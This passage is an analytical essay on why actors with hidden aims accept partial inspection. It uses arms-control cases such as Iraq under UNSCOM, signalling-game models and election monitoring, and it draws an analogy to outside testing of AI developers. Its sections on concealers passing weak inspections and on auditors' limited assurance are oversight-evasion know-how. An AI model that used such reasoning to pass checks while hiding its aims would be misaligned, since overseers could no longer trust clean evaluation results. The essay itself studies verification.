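# Why Actors with Hidden Aims Accept Partial Inspection: Arms-Control Precedents and AI Developers

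## What inspectors do and what partial inspection means

In a weapons inspection, outside experts enter a country to check whether its government has kept a promise not to hold certain weapons. Some governments have let inspectors in while breaking such a promise. Iraq did so in 1991, North Korea in 1992 and Syria in 2013, and each hid part of a weapons programme, or part of the programme's history, from the inspectors. This is puzzling at first, because their job was to find what these governments wanted to hide, and refusing them entry would seem safer.

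Actors with hidden aims accept inspection partly because inspectors rarely get to see everything. Partial inspection is inspection in which the inspected party keeps some control over what inspectors see, when they see it, or what they report. A similar question has come up about companies that build AI systems, because they let outside testers examine those systems on terms the companies largely set. As in Iraq and Syria, one side holds the information and the other gets to look at some of it. The comparison does not imply that any AI developer is hiding something, and a company may have honest reasons for its terms.

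### From declaration to consequences

Most inspection follows the same sequence, starting with a declaration, which is the inspected party's own list of its materials, sites or systems. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991), which set the ceasefire terms after the Gulf War, gave Iraq fifteen days to declare the locations, amounts and types of its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons items and of its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. A state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned such weapons since 1997, has thirty days under *Article III* to declare whether it owns any and, if so, where they are and how many it has.

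Inspectors then compare the list with what they find. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2022) describes the nuclear version in its glossary of inspection terms. Inspectors on a routine visit compare a plant's reports with its records and verify the location, identity, quantity and composition of the nuclear material there. They may take their own measurements and samples, and can leave seals and cameras to cover the time between visits.

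These checks mostly concern whether what the state declared is true (correctness), rather than whether it declared everything it should have (completeness). According to IAEA training slides, a correct declaration supports the conclusion that nobody has diverted the declared nuclear material, and a complete one supports the conclusion that no undeclared material exists.

A declaration can be correct in every line and still be badly incomplete. If a government owns six weapons depots and lists four, inspectors who visit the four will find everything in order. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the convention. According to its *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2025), states had destroyed all 72,304 tons of the chemical weapons they had declared by August 2025. This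 is a strong result about declared weapons, but it doesn't show how many weapons went undeclared.

Completeness is harder to check because inspectors have no list to work from. They can look for discrepancies within the declared material. Nuclear inspectors call the gap between the amount in a plant's books and the amount they can measure "material unaccounted for". Inspectors can also use satellite images, information from other governments, interviews and seized or copied documents. Or they can ask to visit a place that the state never listed, and disputes often begin with such requests. Even with these methods, the IAEA aims for "credible" rather than absolute assurance, and hopes that the risk of early detection will deter states from cheating.

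Inspectors finish by reporting what they found, and other people then decide how to respond. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*, which covers inspections at another state's request, the inspection team reports its factual findings and assesses how much access and cooperation the host gave. The OPCW's Executive Council, a body of member states, then considers whether a breach occurred and what to do about it. The IAEA's Board of Governors has a comparable role and can refer a state to the Security Council, as it did with North Korea in 1993, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002). For Iraq, the Security Council kept the decision for itself. Its ban on buying Iraqi goods would end only once it agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament.

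A government under inspection therefore has two audiences, the inspectors and the states that must act on their report. It may fail to convince the inspectors and still avoid serious consequences if those states disagree among themselves.

### UNSCOM, the IAEA and the OPCW

The UN set up its Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to find Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles and to oversee their destruction. Its powers had no precedent, according to the *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007), a history by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC. UNSCOM's inspectors could visit declared and undeclared sites without notice, copy records, conduct interviews, take aerial photographs and remove samples for analysis abroad. They could also name undeclared sites for the IAEA to inspect, since it handled the nuclear side.

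The IAEA, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear activities in states that have promised, usually under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, not to build nuclear weapons. Its ordinary powers are much narrower than UNSCOM's were. On routine visits, inspectors may enter only "strategic points" agreed in advance with the state, and they generally give between a day's and a week's notice, depending on the material. If a state's information is inadequate, the agency can request a special inspection to see information or places that routine visits don't cover, but it must first consult the state and would normally need its agreement to enter. Since 1997 states have also been able to sign an additional protocol, a supplementary agreement that lets inspectors visit further locations, typically on 24 hours' notice, to resolve questions about whether the state's information is correct and complete.

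The OPCW began work in 1997 and had conducted 3,518 chemical weapons inspections and 4,891 industry inspections by the end of August 2025. Its regular inspections go to declared sites, but any member state can also demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any location in another member state. The host has no right to refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the Executive Council can stop the visit. The Director-General reported in the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) that no state had requested a challenge inspection since 1997. It is therefore hard to know how well the convention's most intrusive tool would work against a determined host.

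### What the inspected party may control

On paper, UNSCOM's powers left Iraq almost no say in the matter. Yet even Iraq wrote its own declaration, and most hosts keep a good deal more control than that. The rules for challenge inspections, which are in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Part X. Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, are a useful guide to how much, because their drafters wanted access to be hard to refuse and still left the host room to negotiate. An inspected party may control five things:

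1. What it declares. The inspected party writes the list from which inspectors start.
2. Which places or systems are open. In a challenge inspection, the host may propose a different boundary around the site. The new boundary must take in the whole of the area that the other state asked for, and it becomes final if the two sides cannot agree within 72 hours of the team's arrival there.
3. How deep access goes. Inside the boundary, the host may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and restrict the analysis of samples to whether certain listed chemicals, or their breakdown products, are present.
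4. When it happens. The host gets at least 12 hours' warning before the team reaches the country. It may then take up to 108 hours, or four and a half days, to let the team into the requested area, although it must meanwhile keep a record of vehicles leaving the site.
5. What becomes public. Here the convention gives the host little power. The final report goes promptly to every member state, and the host may add its own assessment. Other arrangements allow redaction, the removal of passages from a report before publication.

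A generous concession on one of these points may help little if the host concedes nothing on another. For example, visits without notice do not help much when inspectors do not know which building to visit, and full access to declared sites provides no direct information about undeclared ones.

### Outside testing of AI models

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training. The company that builds the model, called the developer, trains it on large amounts of data, gradually adjusting the numbers inside it (its "weights") until it performs well. During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Two checkpoints of the same model may differ considerably in what they can do and how they behave, so a test result applies, strictly speaking, only to the checkpoint the tester was given. A developer may have many versions of a product that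 the public knows by a single name, as well as models it uses only internally.

In an outside evaluation, people who do not work for a model's developer examine the model. They may come from a research group, a commercial firm or a government body. They might give the model tasks to find out whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack, or whether it pursues goals that its user did not set. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes more rigorous outside checks on AI companies, cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation that found safety problems, which developers then addressed before release.

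A weapons inspector's rights come from a treaty or a Security Council resolution, while an AI tester who wants more than public access usually depends on a contract with the company being tested. Brundage and colleagues note that companies tend to negotiate these contracts one by one, that the public rarely sees the terms, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Scope means the models, systems, records and people that the tester may examine. A developer may therefore have some control over all five points listed above.

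The inspection sequence applies only loosely to AI. The developer's own account of its model and safeguards takes the place of a declaration, and a tester can check the correctness of particular claims in it, such as how much computing power went into training. Completeness is harder to check because testers who examine a public product learn nothing directly about other models, and Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer might use certain dangerous systems only internally. The last step, deciding what to do about a bad result, differs most. There is often no equivalent of the Executive Council, and the developer may make that decision itself, although customers, insurers and regulators can also respond to findings that reach them.

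Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for outside tests, based on how much the auditor must take on trust. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. Only at the highest level could they rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at the lowest level and judged that the top two were not yet feasible. On that assessment, the outside tests of the time were much more like routine visits to declared sites than searches for undeclared ones.

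### Ordinary secrecy and hidden aims

Restricted access is weak evidence of concealment, because honest parties restrict access too. States protect military installations that have nothing to do with banned weapons, and chemical companies protect their production methods. AI developers have to protect trade secrets, users' data, and details that could help criminals get around a model's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues want much deeper access for auditors, but accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential. Inspectors also keep secrets, as UNMOVIC did when it removed or generalised many technical details in its history of Iraq's programmes to avoid helping anyone else build the same weapons.

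A party with hidden aims has a different reason to restrict access, because full access would reveal what the inspection is meant to find. The two motives can produce identical behaviour, since a sheet over a machine looks the same whether it covers a secret radar or part of a nerve agent plant.

The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this problem by attaching a duty to the right to withhold. Under its managed access rules, the host may protect sensitive equipment and information, but not to hide a breach. If it withholds something, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that the thing is unrelated to the suspected breach. For example, it could lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. Similarly, the IAEA's additional protocol lets a state ask for arrangements that protect commercial secrets, but these must still let the agency do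 what it needs to give credible assurance that the location contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

An honest host can often meet this duty without much difficulty, whereas a host with something to hide may have to stall or offer a substitute that does not resolve the inspectors' question. Refusing every reasonable alternative is therefore stronger evidence of concealment than the initial refusal of access. It is still not proof, because people can disagree about what is reasonable, and an honest state with a sensitive site may also run out of alternatives. Outsiders usually have even less evidence about AI developers, because as long as the contracts stay private, they cannot tell whether a developer that withheld something from a tester had to offer a substitute.

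## When an actor with something to hide gains by accepting inspection

A government with something to hide gambles when it lets inspectors in. If they miss what it is hiding, other governments may treat it as honest. If they find it, the government will probably end up worse off than if it had kept them out. A small model helps show when the gamble is worth taking and how much outsiders can learn from an actor's decision to take it.

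Economists call models of this kind signalling games. One side knows something about itself that the other side tries to work out from the first side's behaviour. Here the side under suspicion is either honest or a concealer, which hides something the inspectors are looking for. Honest actors often accept inspection, so a concealer may mimic them by accepting it too, hoping that outsiders will think it is honest.

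### The concealer's gamble

Suppose that a concealer accepts. The detection probability, q, is the chance that inspectors find what an actor is hiding, given that it is hiding something. With probability 1 − q they find nothing, and the concealer receives B, the benefit of being believed. With probability q they find it, and the concealer suffers a penalty, L. Either way it has already paid k, the cost of hiding. If it refuses inspection, it gets R, which is zero if nothing happens to those who refuse and negative if other people punish them. The concealer accepts when its average payoff from accepting is higher than its payoff from refusing:

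(1 − q)B − qL − k > R

If B = 10, L = 30 and k = 1, in arbitrary units, the left side is 9 − 40q. At q = 0.1, accepting inspection yields 5 on average, so a concealer that would lose nothing by refusing (R = 0) would still accept. At q = 0.3, it yields −3, and the concealer would refuse. The break-even point is q = 0.225. The concealer will therefore accept inspectors who have a one-in-five chance of catching it, even though it loses three times as much if caught as it gains if believed.

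The general formula for the break-even point is (B − k − R)/(B + L). Doubling the penalty to 60 lowers it from 0.225 to about 0.13. Raising the cost of hiding from 1 to 5 has almost the same effect, and inspectors can sometimes raise that cost without finding anything. The academic blog Duck of Minerva points out that the most likely places to build a banned weapon are also the cheapest. Inspectors who watch those places leave a cheat with only the more expensive ones.

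### What a concealer may want

B covers several motives. The simplest is relief from sanctions or some other reward for good behaviour. In *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, Benson and Wen (2012) asked why so many states had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections. By their count, 190 countries had joined and only India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were outside it, even though a state outside the treaty can keep its rivals guessing about whether it has nuclear weapons, and that doubt may deter them from attacking.

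Benson and Wen compared two games between a powerful state and a weaker one that might build nuclear weapons. In both games the powerful state does not know how badly the weaker one wants them, but only in the game with inspections can it see whether the weaker state has armed. They found that inspections made peace without new weapons more likely under most conditions. The powerful state was also more willing to pay for restraint it could check, because it was less likely to waste its money. However, the inspectors in their game never miss anything. Where real inspectors do, offering payment for accepting inspection will also attract states that plan to take the money and cheat.

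A concealer may accept inspections to gain time. Before UNMOVIC had begun work in Iraq, the Washington Institute, a US think tank, warned that Saddam Hussein could offer to cooperate and then delay until the sense of crisis had passed. In the model, suppose that each visit has an independent 10% chance of finding the hidden item, and that the concealer gets its reward only after the last visit. The chance of detection is 19% over two visits and 27% over three. With the numbers above and R = 0, the concealer would agree to two visits but not to three. This suggests why a concealer might accept inspections in principle and then delay so that few take place.

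Some leaders accept inspection because they want legitimacy abroad or with their own public. Others may want to learn what the inspectors know, since inspectors can hardly ask about a building without showing that they have heard of it. An actor that learns which of its secrets the inspectors already know can admit to those and keep quiet about the rest.

Finally, a concealer may be confident that inspectors will look in the wrong place. The Washington Institute noted that before 1990 the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq and failed to uncover a nuclear weapons programme that had cost billions of dollars. When q is close to zero, even a huge penalty does little to deter. At q = 0.01, a concealer facing a penalty of 300, ten times the figure used above, still expects to gain 5.9 by accepting. Extra visits to the same declared sites don't help much either.

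### Why pressure draws concealers in

Now suppose that other states punish refusal with sanctions or the threat of an attack, so that R = −5. The concealer accepts if 9 − 40q is greater than −5, which is true when q is below 0.35. Concealers with a detection probability between 0.225 and 0.35 used to refuse, and now they accept. They still expect to lose by accepting, but less than they would by refusing. At q = 0.3, the average loss is 3 instead of 5.

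Pressure to accept inspection therefore leads concealers, as well as honest actors, to accept it. The pressure may still be worthwhile, because at q = 0.3 inspectors will catch three in ten of the concealers who would otherwise have kept them out. But the other seven will receive a clean report, and outsiders who treat acceptance as a sign of good faith will be wrong about all ten.

An actor can also let inspectors into the country and then block particular visits, which may do it much less harm than refusing inspection outright. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2010), a magazine for American diplomats, Saddam Hussein learned that the worst likely response to an hour or two of obstruction was continued sanctions and very limited military strikes.

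These calculations hold B fixed for simplicity. In practice, outsiders who know that an inspection was weak should give less credit for passing it. If passing an inspection with q = 0.1 earned only 4 instead of 10, accepting would be worth −0.4 on average, and a concealer that could refuse without penalty would refuse. Concealers therefore gain from mimicry partly because outsiders generously reward passing weak inspections.

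### How much a clean report should reassure

Let p be the chance, before any inspection, that an actor is honest, and let a be the chance that a concealer accepts. Assume that honest actors always accept and that inspectors never raise a false alarm. After a clean report, the chance that the actor is honest is:

p / (p + (1 − p)a(1 − q))

To illustrate the formula, suppose that 70 of 100 actors are honest and 30 are concealers (p = 0.7), and that all of them accept (a = 1). If q = 0.1, inspectors catch 3 concealers and miss 27. Of the 97 actors with clean reports, 70 are honest, so an outsider's estimate of the probability that such an actor is honest should rise only from 0.70 to 0.72. If q = 0.8, inspectors catch 24 concealers and miss 6, and the estimate should rise to 0.92.

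The second figure needs a qualification. With the payoffs used earlier, a concealer that knew q was 0.8 would expect to lose 23 by accepting, so it would accept only if refusing cost more than that. If refusing costs 5, concealers who know their chances will accept only up to q = 0.35, and at that level a clean report raises the belief that an actor is honest to just 0.78. As long as concealers who know the odds are still willing to accept an inspection, passing it can be only moderate evidence of honesty.

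Game theorists call the possible outcomes pooling and separating. In a pooling outcome, honest actors and concealers behave alike, so outsiders learn only from what the inspectors find. In a separating outcome, they behave differently; for example, honest actors accept inspection and concealers refuse it (a = 0). A clean report then proves honesty, at least under the model's assumptions.

Many real cases probably fall in between. If half the concealers refuse and q is only 0.1, the belief after a clean report is 0.84. If every concealer accepted, inspectors would need to raise q to 0.55 to get the same result. Much of the value of a good inspection may therefore come from concealers refusing it.

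### Honest actors with secrets

The calculations so far assume that honest actors lose nothing by letting inspectors in. Suppose instead that inspection would expose an honest actor's legitimate secrets, which are worth 12. The actor gains 10 from being believed and loses 12, so accepting is worth −2. It refuses if there is no penalty for refusing, and accepts if the penalty is 5. The table compares this actor with the concealer.

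| Detection probability | Concealer's payoff from accepting | Honest actor's payoff from accepting | Who refuses if R = 0 | Who refuses if R = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | −2 | Only the honest actor | Neither |
| 0.3 | −3 | −2 | Both | Neither |
| 0.4 | −7 | −2 | Both | Only the concealer |

When inspection is weak and refusal is free, only the honest actor refuses, so anyone who took refusal as a sign of guilt would mistake the honest actor for the concealer and the concealer for the honest actor. At q = 0.3 with free refusal, both the honest actor and the concealer refuse. If 20 of the 70 honest actors in the earlier example have such secrets, there will be 50 refusals, 30 of them from concealers. An outsider who sees a refusal should then raise the estimated chance of guilt from 30% to 60%, but two in five of those who refused are innocent.

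Refusal clearly identifies concealers in only one of the table's six combinations, where punishment is severe enough that the honest actor accepts inspection and detection is good enough that the concealer still refuses. Even this result depends on how much the honest actor's secrets are worth, since an honest actor with secrets worth 20 would refuse too.

Arms races are expensive, and both sides would often be better off if they agreed not to arm and let inspectors check. Such agreements are nonetheless rare. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this to the transparency-security trade-off, in which access that would prove compliance may also expose secrets and make the inspected party less safe. For example, an inspector who checks a military base for banned missiles may also learn how best to attack it.

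In their model, one state might arm secretly and a rival monitors it. A deal must give the rival a high enough chance of detecting cheating to deter the first state from trying it. The deal must also not reveal so much that the rival would rather use what it learns, by attacking or building up its own forces, than keep to the deal. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than is safe, no deal is possible. If monitoring carried no such risk, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because the first state could accept more monitoring.

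The small model can reproduce the main result. Suppose refusal carries no penalty, and deeper inspection exposes more secrets, so that the honest actor loses 30q at inspection level q. The honest actor accepts inspection up to q = 0.33, while concealers refuse above 0.225. Between those levels only the honest actor accepts, which distinguishes it from concealers. If the loss is 60q, the honest actor refuses above about 0.17, where concealers still accept, and no level of inspection separates them.

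The severity of the trade-off depends on the weapon and on what else the inspectors would see. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the nuclear material for a bomb with a ban on turning that material into a weapon. Production happens in a few large plants. Weapon assembly is small enough that it could happen at many military bases, so checking it would expose far more of a country's defences.

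Their historical evidence fits the theory fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and which spies could count without help from inspectors. They failed to limit armies and air forces. Civilian aircraft production was hard to tell from military production without inspections, and Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks were. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain feared that if France saw this weakness, it would stop trusting Britain's promise to protect it against Germany.

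In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, which the Soviet Union rejected. American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because it would have exposed too many US secrets. The two sides settled for narrower access in the final treaty, including a sensor at a missile plant that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

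Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending, because they chose their cases to be varied and earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks are hard to satisfy mainly because the trade-off rules out the inspections those hawks demand.

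Coe and Vaynman think three things could ease the trade-off: better satellites and sensors, which let states check on each other from outside; open societies, which have fewer secrets to expose; and a neutral inspector who reports only whether the host is complying. But the host must trust that its rivals have not placed spies on the inspector's team. Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of such spies explains much of Iraq's obstruction before 2003, which American officials took as evidence of hidden weapons.

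### Why leaders who cheat invite election observers

Elections are a useful test of these ideas because there have been far more of them than weapons inspections. Governments can decide whether to invite foreign observers, and Hyde (2011), in *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma*, found that observers were monitoring more than 80% of the world's elections by 2006. Even Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe and Slobodan Milošević of Yugoslavia sought reputable observers, though one might expect a leader who plans to steal an election to keep them out.

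Hyde, a political scientist, calls a leader who is willing to rig an election a pseudo-democrat. Such a leader faces a dilemma, because observers may expose the fraud, but refusing to invite them looks like an admission of it. Before the 1960s, almost no government invited observers, honest or not, so nobody could infer anything from their absence. Then some leaders who were committed to democracy began inviting observers to prove it. After the Cold War, Western governments offered larger rewards for being democratic, including aid and membership of international organisations. These rewards tempted cheats to invite observers too, and once most governments were doing so, refusal became suspicious.

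In the terms used above, governments pooled on not inviting observers, then partly separated, then largely pooled on inviting them. Hyde gives a formal condition for a pseudo-democrat to invite observers. The reward for being seen as democratic, multiplied by the chance of winning and the chance that observers find nothing, must exceed the political harm of letting foreigners judge the election plus the extra burden of cheating in front of them.

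This is close to the concealer's condition, except that a leader whom observers catch misses the reward but faces no further penalty. If L is zero in the small model, with R = 0 and the other numbers unchanged, concealers accept inspection up to q = 0.9. Mild penalties may therefore help explain why so many leaders invited observers who went on to criticise them, as happened in about 35% of observed elections between 1995 and 2005. Donors did penalise Haiti after observers condemned its 2000 elections, by suspending aid or sending it through private organisations. But Hyde notes that many donors are reluctant to cut off very poor countries or strategic allies.

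Her data cover 1,759 elections in 157 countries between 1960 and 2006. From 1970 to 1990, governments that invited observers were more democratic than the world average. After 1990 this difference disappeared, as one would expect if governments that cheated had begun to copy honest ones. By 2006, observers were also attending nearly all the elections that people had feared would be rigged. Countries that received more US military aid were less likely to invite observers, perhaps because they risked little by refusing, although this result depends on including Egypt and Israel. These are correlations, and much else changed when the Cold War ended.

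There is better evidence that observation hurts candidates who cheat. In Armenia's 2003 presidential election, observers were assigned to polling stations almost at random. In the first round, the incumbent, Robert Kocharian, won about 54% of the vote at stations without observers and 48% at stations that observers visited. In the second round, the gap was about 2 percentage points. Observers covered 70% of stations in the capital but only 28% in one other region, which could have distorted the comparison, but the first-round gap barely changed when Hyde controlled for whether stations were urban or rural. The most likely explanation is that officials stuffed fewer ballot boxes when foreign observers were present.

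It is less clear how much a bad report hurts a government. Inviting observers was associated with a rise of 1.7 points on a widely used 21-point scale of democracy, and a negative report was associated with a fall of almost 1 point. These figures would leave a criticised government slightly ahead of one that had invited nobody. However, the people who compile the scale take observers' reports into account, so the comparison is partly circular.

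Some scholars dispute Hyde's explanation. Judith Kelley, another political scientist, gives more credit to activists who campaigned for election monitoring. Hyde replies that there is little sign of such campaigns before the Cold War ended, and that between the 1950s and 1990 the United Nations turned down many invitations to monitor elections. The dispute is mainly about how the practice began. Kelley also argues that honest governments always had a reason to invite monitors, so outsiders could infer that those who refused meant to cheat.

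Other critics argue that election observation may do harm, or that observers have failed to condemn plainly unfair elections. Hyde accepts that leaders have moved towards forms of cheating that observers are less likely to criticise, such as biased media coverage. But she points out that if observers had been certain to detect fraud from the start, cheats would never have invited them, and observers could not have deterred fraud in the countries where it was worst.

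This defence of imperfect inspection is reasonable, but it applies better to elections than to weapons. Most election fraud happens around a known date, when opposition parties and local monitors are also looking for it, and there will usually be another election in a few years. A stock of weapons can stay hidden in an unvisited building for much longer, and a mistaken clean report may let a government keep it permanently.

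Hyde suggests that a similar expectation developed around weapons inspections, and outsiders assumed that any government resisting inspectors must have banned weapons. Her example is Iraq, which had none by 2003. Hyde disagrees with Coe and Vaynman about why Iraq resisted, but the assumption was wrong on either account.

### Divided governments, mistakes and unknown odds

The model treats a government as one person with one set of payoffs. But when a president decides to cooperate, the officials who hold the documents may have their own reasons not to, such as fear of punishment for what the documents contain. Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* that subordinates' failure to reliably carry out their leader's wishes was a pervasive problem in Iraq. Officials there went on acting as if they had something to hide even after Saddam Hussein ordered full cooperation in August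 1995, according to the Belfer Center's seminar notice, also titled *Cheater's Dilemma*. Outsiders who assume that such behaviour follows a single plan may take it for deception when it is mostly the result of disorder.

People also miscalculate. A concealer that puts q at 0.1 when it is really 0.3 expects to gain 5 by accepting, but its true average payoff is a loss of 3. Leaders can badly misjudge their own position. Hyde notes that authoritarian rulers have sometimes been surprised to lose elections they organised. Leaders may also misjudge what their opponents believe. According to The Foreign Service Journal, Saddam Hussein felt that the United States must know the true state of his weapons programmes. If so, he may have seen less need to prove it.

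The hardest problem is that nobody can observe q directly. Inspectors know how many violations they have found but not how many they have missed, so ten clean reports could come from ten honest hosts or from ten inspections that missed violations. Suppose all concealers accept inspection, and an outsider thinks q is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.8. With p = 0.7, a clean report should raise the outsider's belief that the host is honest to 81%. It should also raise the outsider's belief that the inspection was weak (q = 0.1) from 50% to 56%, because weak inspections produce clean reports more often.

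A concealer may be able to estimate q better than anyone else, since it knows where the hidden item is. If half of the 30 concealers face a detection probability of 0.1 and the other half 0.8, each knows its own probability, and refusing carries no penalty, then only the 15 who face 0.1 will accept. An outsider who applied the average detection probability, 0.45, to those 15 would expect inspectors to catch about seven of them, but inspectors would catch only one or two on average.

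## Iraq, 1991 to 2003: incomplete declarations and secret destruction

When Iraq admitted weapons inspectors after the Gulf War, its leaders expected the inspections to be short and the inspectors to be fairly easy to mislead. They had some reason to, since the IAEA had inspected Iraq for years without finding its nuclear weapons programme. They also had reason not to refuse, because both the ceasefire and any relief from sanctions depended on inspection. Iraq therefore accepted, declared some of its weapons and hid the rest. It secretly destroyed most of the hidden weapons within months, but never convinced other governments that it had.

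Researchers know an unusual amount about how Iraq's leaders reasoned, because Saddam Hussein recorded many of his meetings and American forces captured the recordings in 2003. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) is about why threats between states so often fail, and its chapter on Iraq, *Sanctions with Inspectors*, draws heavily on these recordings.

### What Iraq declared and what it held back

Security Council Resolution 687, adopted on 3 April 1991, required Iraq to declare its banned weapons and destroy them under international supervision. Iraq began concealing its nuclear weapons work almost at once. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Concealment* (2008) reproduces an UNSCOM briefing about a document dated 4 April, which inspectors found four years later. In the document, a "high-level Committee" gave orders on how to hide the true purpose of Al Atheer, a plant for designing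 and building nuclear weapons.

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who ran Iraq's military industries, wanted Iraq to disclose as little as possible in its declarations. That spring, Pauly reports, he told Jafar Dhia Jafar, the scientist preparing the nuclear declaration, "Don't write about anything except the activities that are known already."

Iraq also chose carefully which weapons to give up. The Iraq Inquiry, a British public inquiry into the 2003 war, quotes a January 1999 report by UNSCOM. UNSCOM deduced that Iraq had handed over part of its stocks, mainly the least modern, and had kept production equipment and the technical documents needed to restart its programmes. Iraq also hid the extent of its work on VX, an extremely toxic nerve agent.

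In *Amb. Richard Butler's Presentation to the UN Security Council*, Butler (1998), then UNSCOM's chairman, compared what Iraq had declared with what it had kept back. The table gives his figures and the share held back, calculated from them.

| Item | Declared | Held back | Share held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational missiles | 48 | 85 | 64% |
| Conventional missile warheads | 18 | 83 | 82% |
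| Chemical and biological missile warheads | 30 | 45 | 60% |
| Operational launchers | 5 | 9 | 64% |
| Chemical weapons, filled and empty | 38,000 | 46,000 | 55% |
| Biological weapons | 0 | All | 100% |

These figures are less exact than they look, because some come from Iraq's own later statements. UNMOVIC gives different totals, reporting that Iraq eventually admitted to having left out more than 24,000 chemical munitions and 92 missiles. The two counts may cover different things, but both show that Iraq withheld a large part of its arsenal.

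The partial declaration also gave inspectors a lot of work. According to Butler's summary, UNSCOM spent 1991 to 1993 mostly on "the obvious", meaning the known missiles, chemical munitions and production plants.

### Secret destruction and the admission of March 1992

Iraq's plan began to fail in June 1991, when IAEA inspectors saw undeclared calutrons on Iraqi trucks. Calutrons are giant electromagnets that can enrich uranium for a bomb. Tucker, a former UNSCOM inspector, writes in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (1996) that the trucks vanished from one military base, that American satellites helped trace them to another, and that Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors chasing the trucks.

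On 30 June, two days after the shooting, Iraq set up a committee under Tariq Aziz, a senior minister, to decide what to do about the weapons and materials it was still hiding. A week later, Iraq declared its nuclear programme. UNSCOM believed the committee also decided to secretly destroy other hidden weapons.

That summer, Iraqi teams blew up missiles and warheads and buried the remains in the desert. They melted down other equipment and threw parts of missile guidance systems into rivers and canals. A 2004 CIA review, which Pauly quotes, concluded that Iraq was trying to make its false declarations correct "in a legalistic sense". If the undeclared weapons no longer existed, inspectors could find nothing to contradict the declarations. Aziz also feared that admitting to the weapons would give the United States a pretext to attack.

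Iraq was still a concealer after the summer of 1991, but it now had far fewer weapons to hide and much more evidence that it had once owned them.

Iraq had not destroyed everything, either. Butler said that at least three missiles survived the summer, and Iraq later claimed to have destroyed them in October. An officer of the Special Republican Guard, one of the units closest to Saddam Hussein, hid equipment for making missile engines at his villa until March 1992. UNSCOM also found that more than 100 vehicles had gathered at Al Alam in early July. Iraq denied this and said there had been about ten truckloads at the site. UNSCOM could not find out what the vehicles had carried.

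In March 1992, Iraq admitted that it had kept banned weapons after the ceasefire and said that it had destroyed them all the previous summer. The claim of destruction was mostly true of the weapons themselves. But Iraq still did not disclose its biological weapons, its large-scale VX production or its success in making missile engines. When UNSCOM learned of these in 1995, it concluded that the 1992 declaration was also fraudulent.

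### Why Iraq could not prove that the weapons were gone

If Iraq had followed Resolution 687, inspectors would have counted each weapon and watched its destruction. Because Iraq destroyed weapons in secret, inspectors had to reconstruct what had happened from debris, photographs, documents and the recollections of people who had been ordered to mislead them. Iraq told the Security Council in 1997 that it had kept no records because it was "not foreseen that Iraq needed to prove the destruction to anybody".

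Inspectors tried to settle the matter with a material balance, which is a simple sum:

weapons remaining = (weapons imported + weapons made) − (weapons used + weapons destroyed)

To show that it has no warheads left, a state must establish every number on the right side of the equation. If it made between 90 and 110 warheads and inspectors have identified the remains of 90, up to 20 could still exist. More digging cannot reduce that range much when the uncertainty is about how many were made. Iraq had this problem with the missile warheads it produced itself. A group of international experts found the evidence for its production figure unsatisfactory, so nobody could be sure how many destroyed warheads to look for.

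The physical evidence was poor too. Iraq estimated that it had destroyed about 100 tonnes of missile-engine material at Al Alam, but inspectors could account for only 12. Iraq then explained that its teams had secretly dug up much of it in 1992 and melted it. Inspectors looked for the metal from this and other melting operations and found 50 of the expected 200 tonnes. Iraq then said that some of the material had gone into rivers and canals.

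Iraq made matters worse by tampering with the sites. In 1992 its teams planted pieces of conventional warheads where they claimed to have destroyed chemical and biological ones, and Iraq relied on this false evidence until February 1998. When inspectors found fragments of such warheads at a place Iraq had not mentioned, officials said that a farmer had dug them up elsewhere, carried them a kilometre and reburied them two metres deep. Iraq also claimed to have destroyed some missile launchers in July 1991 at a site where aerial photographs from the time showed no activity. After coaching its witnesses for six years to support this story, Iraq changed the date to October.

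Butler acknowledged that some of Iraq's accounts had proved correct, but inspectors could tell which ones only by checking them against other evidence. Iraq's statements alone had therefore become almost worthless to them.

Iraq would not hand over records of what had happened to its fuel for Scud missiles, so inspectors reasonably suspected that it still had a missile force. Butler argued in 1998 that the only reason to keep such fuel was to use it in banned engines. After the invasion, the CIA found that Iraq had hidden the records because they would have revealed that it had made one of the fuel's ingredients itself before 1991.

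### How inspectors uncovered the biological programme

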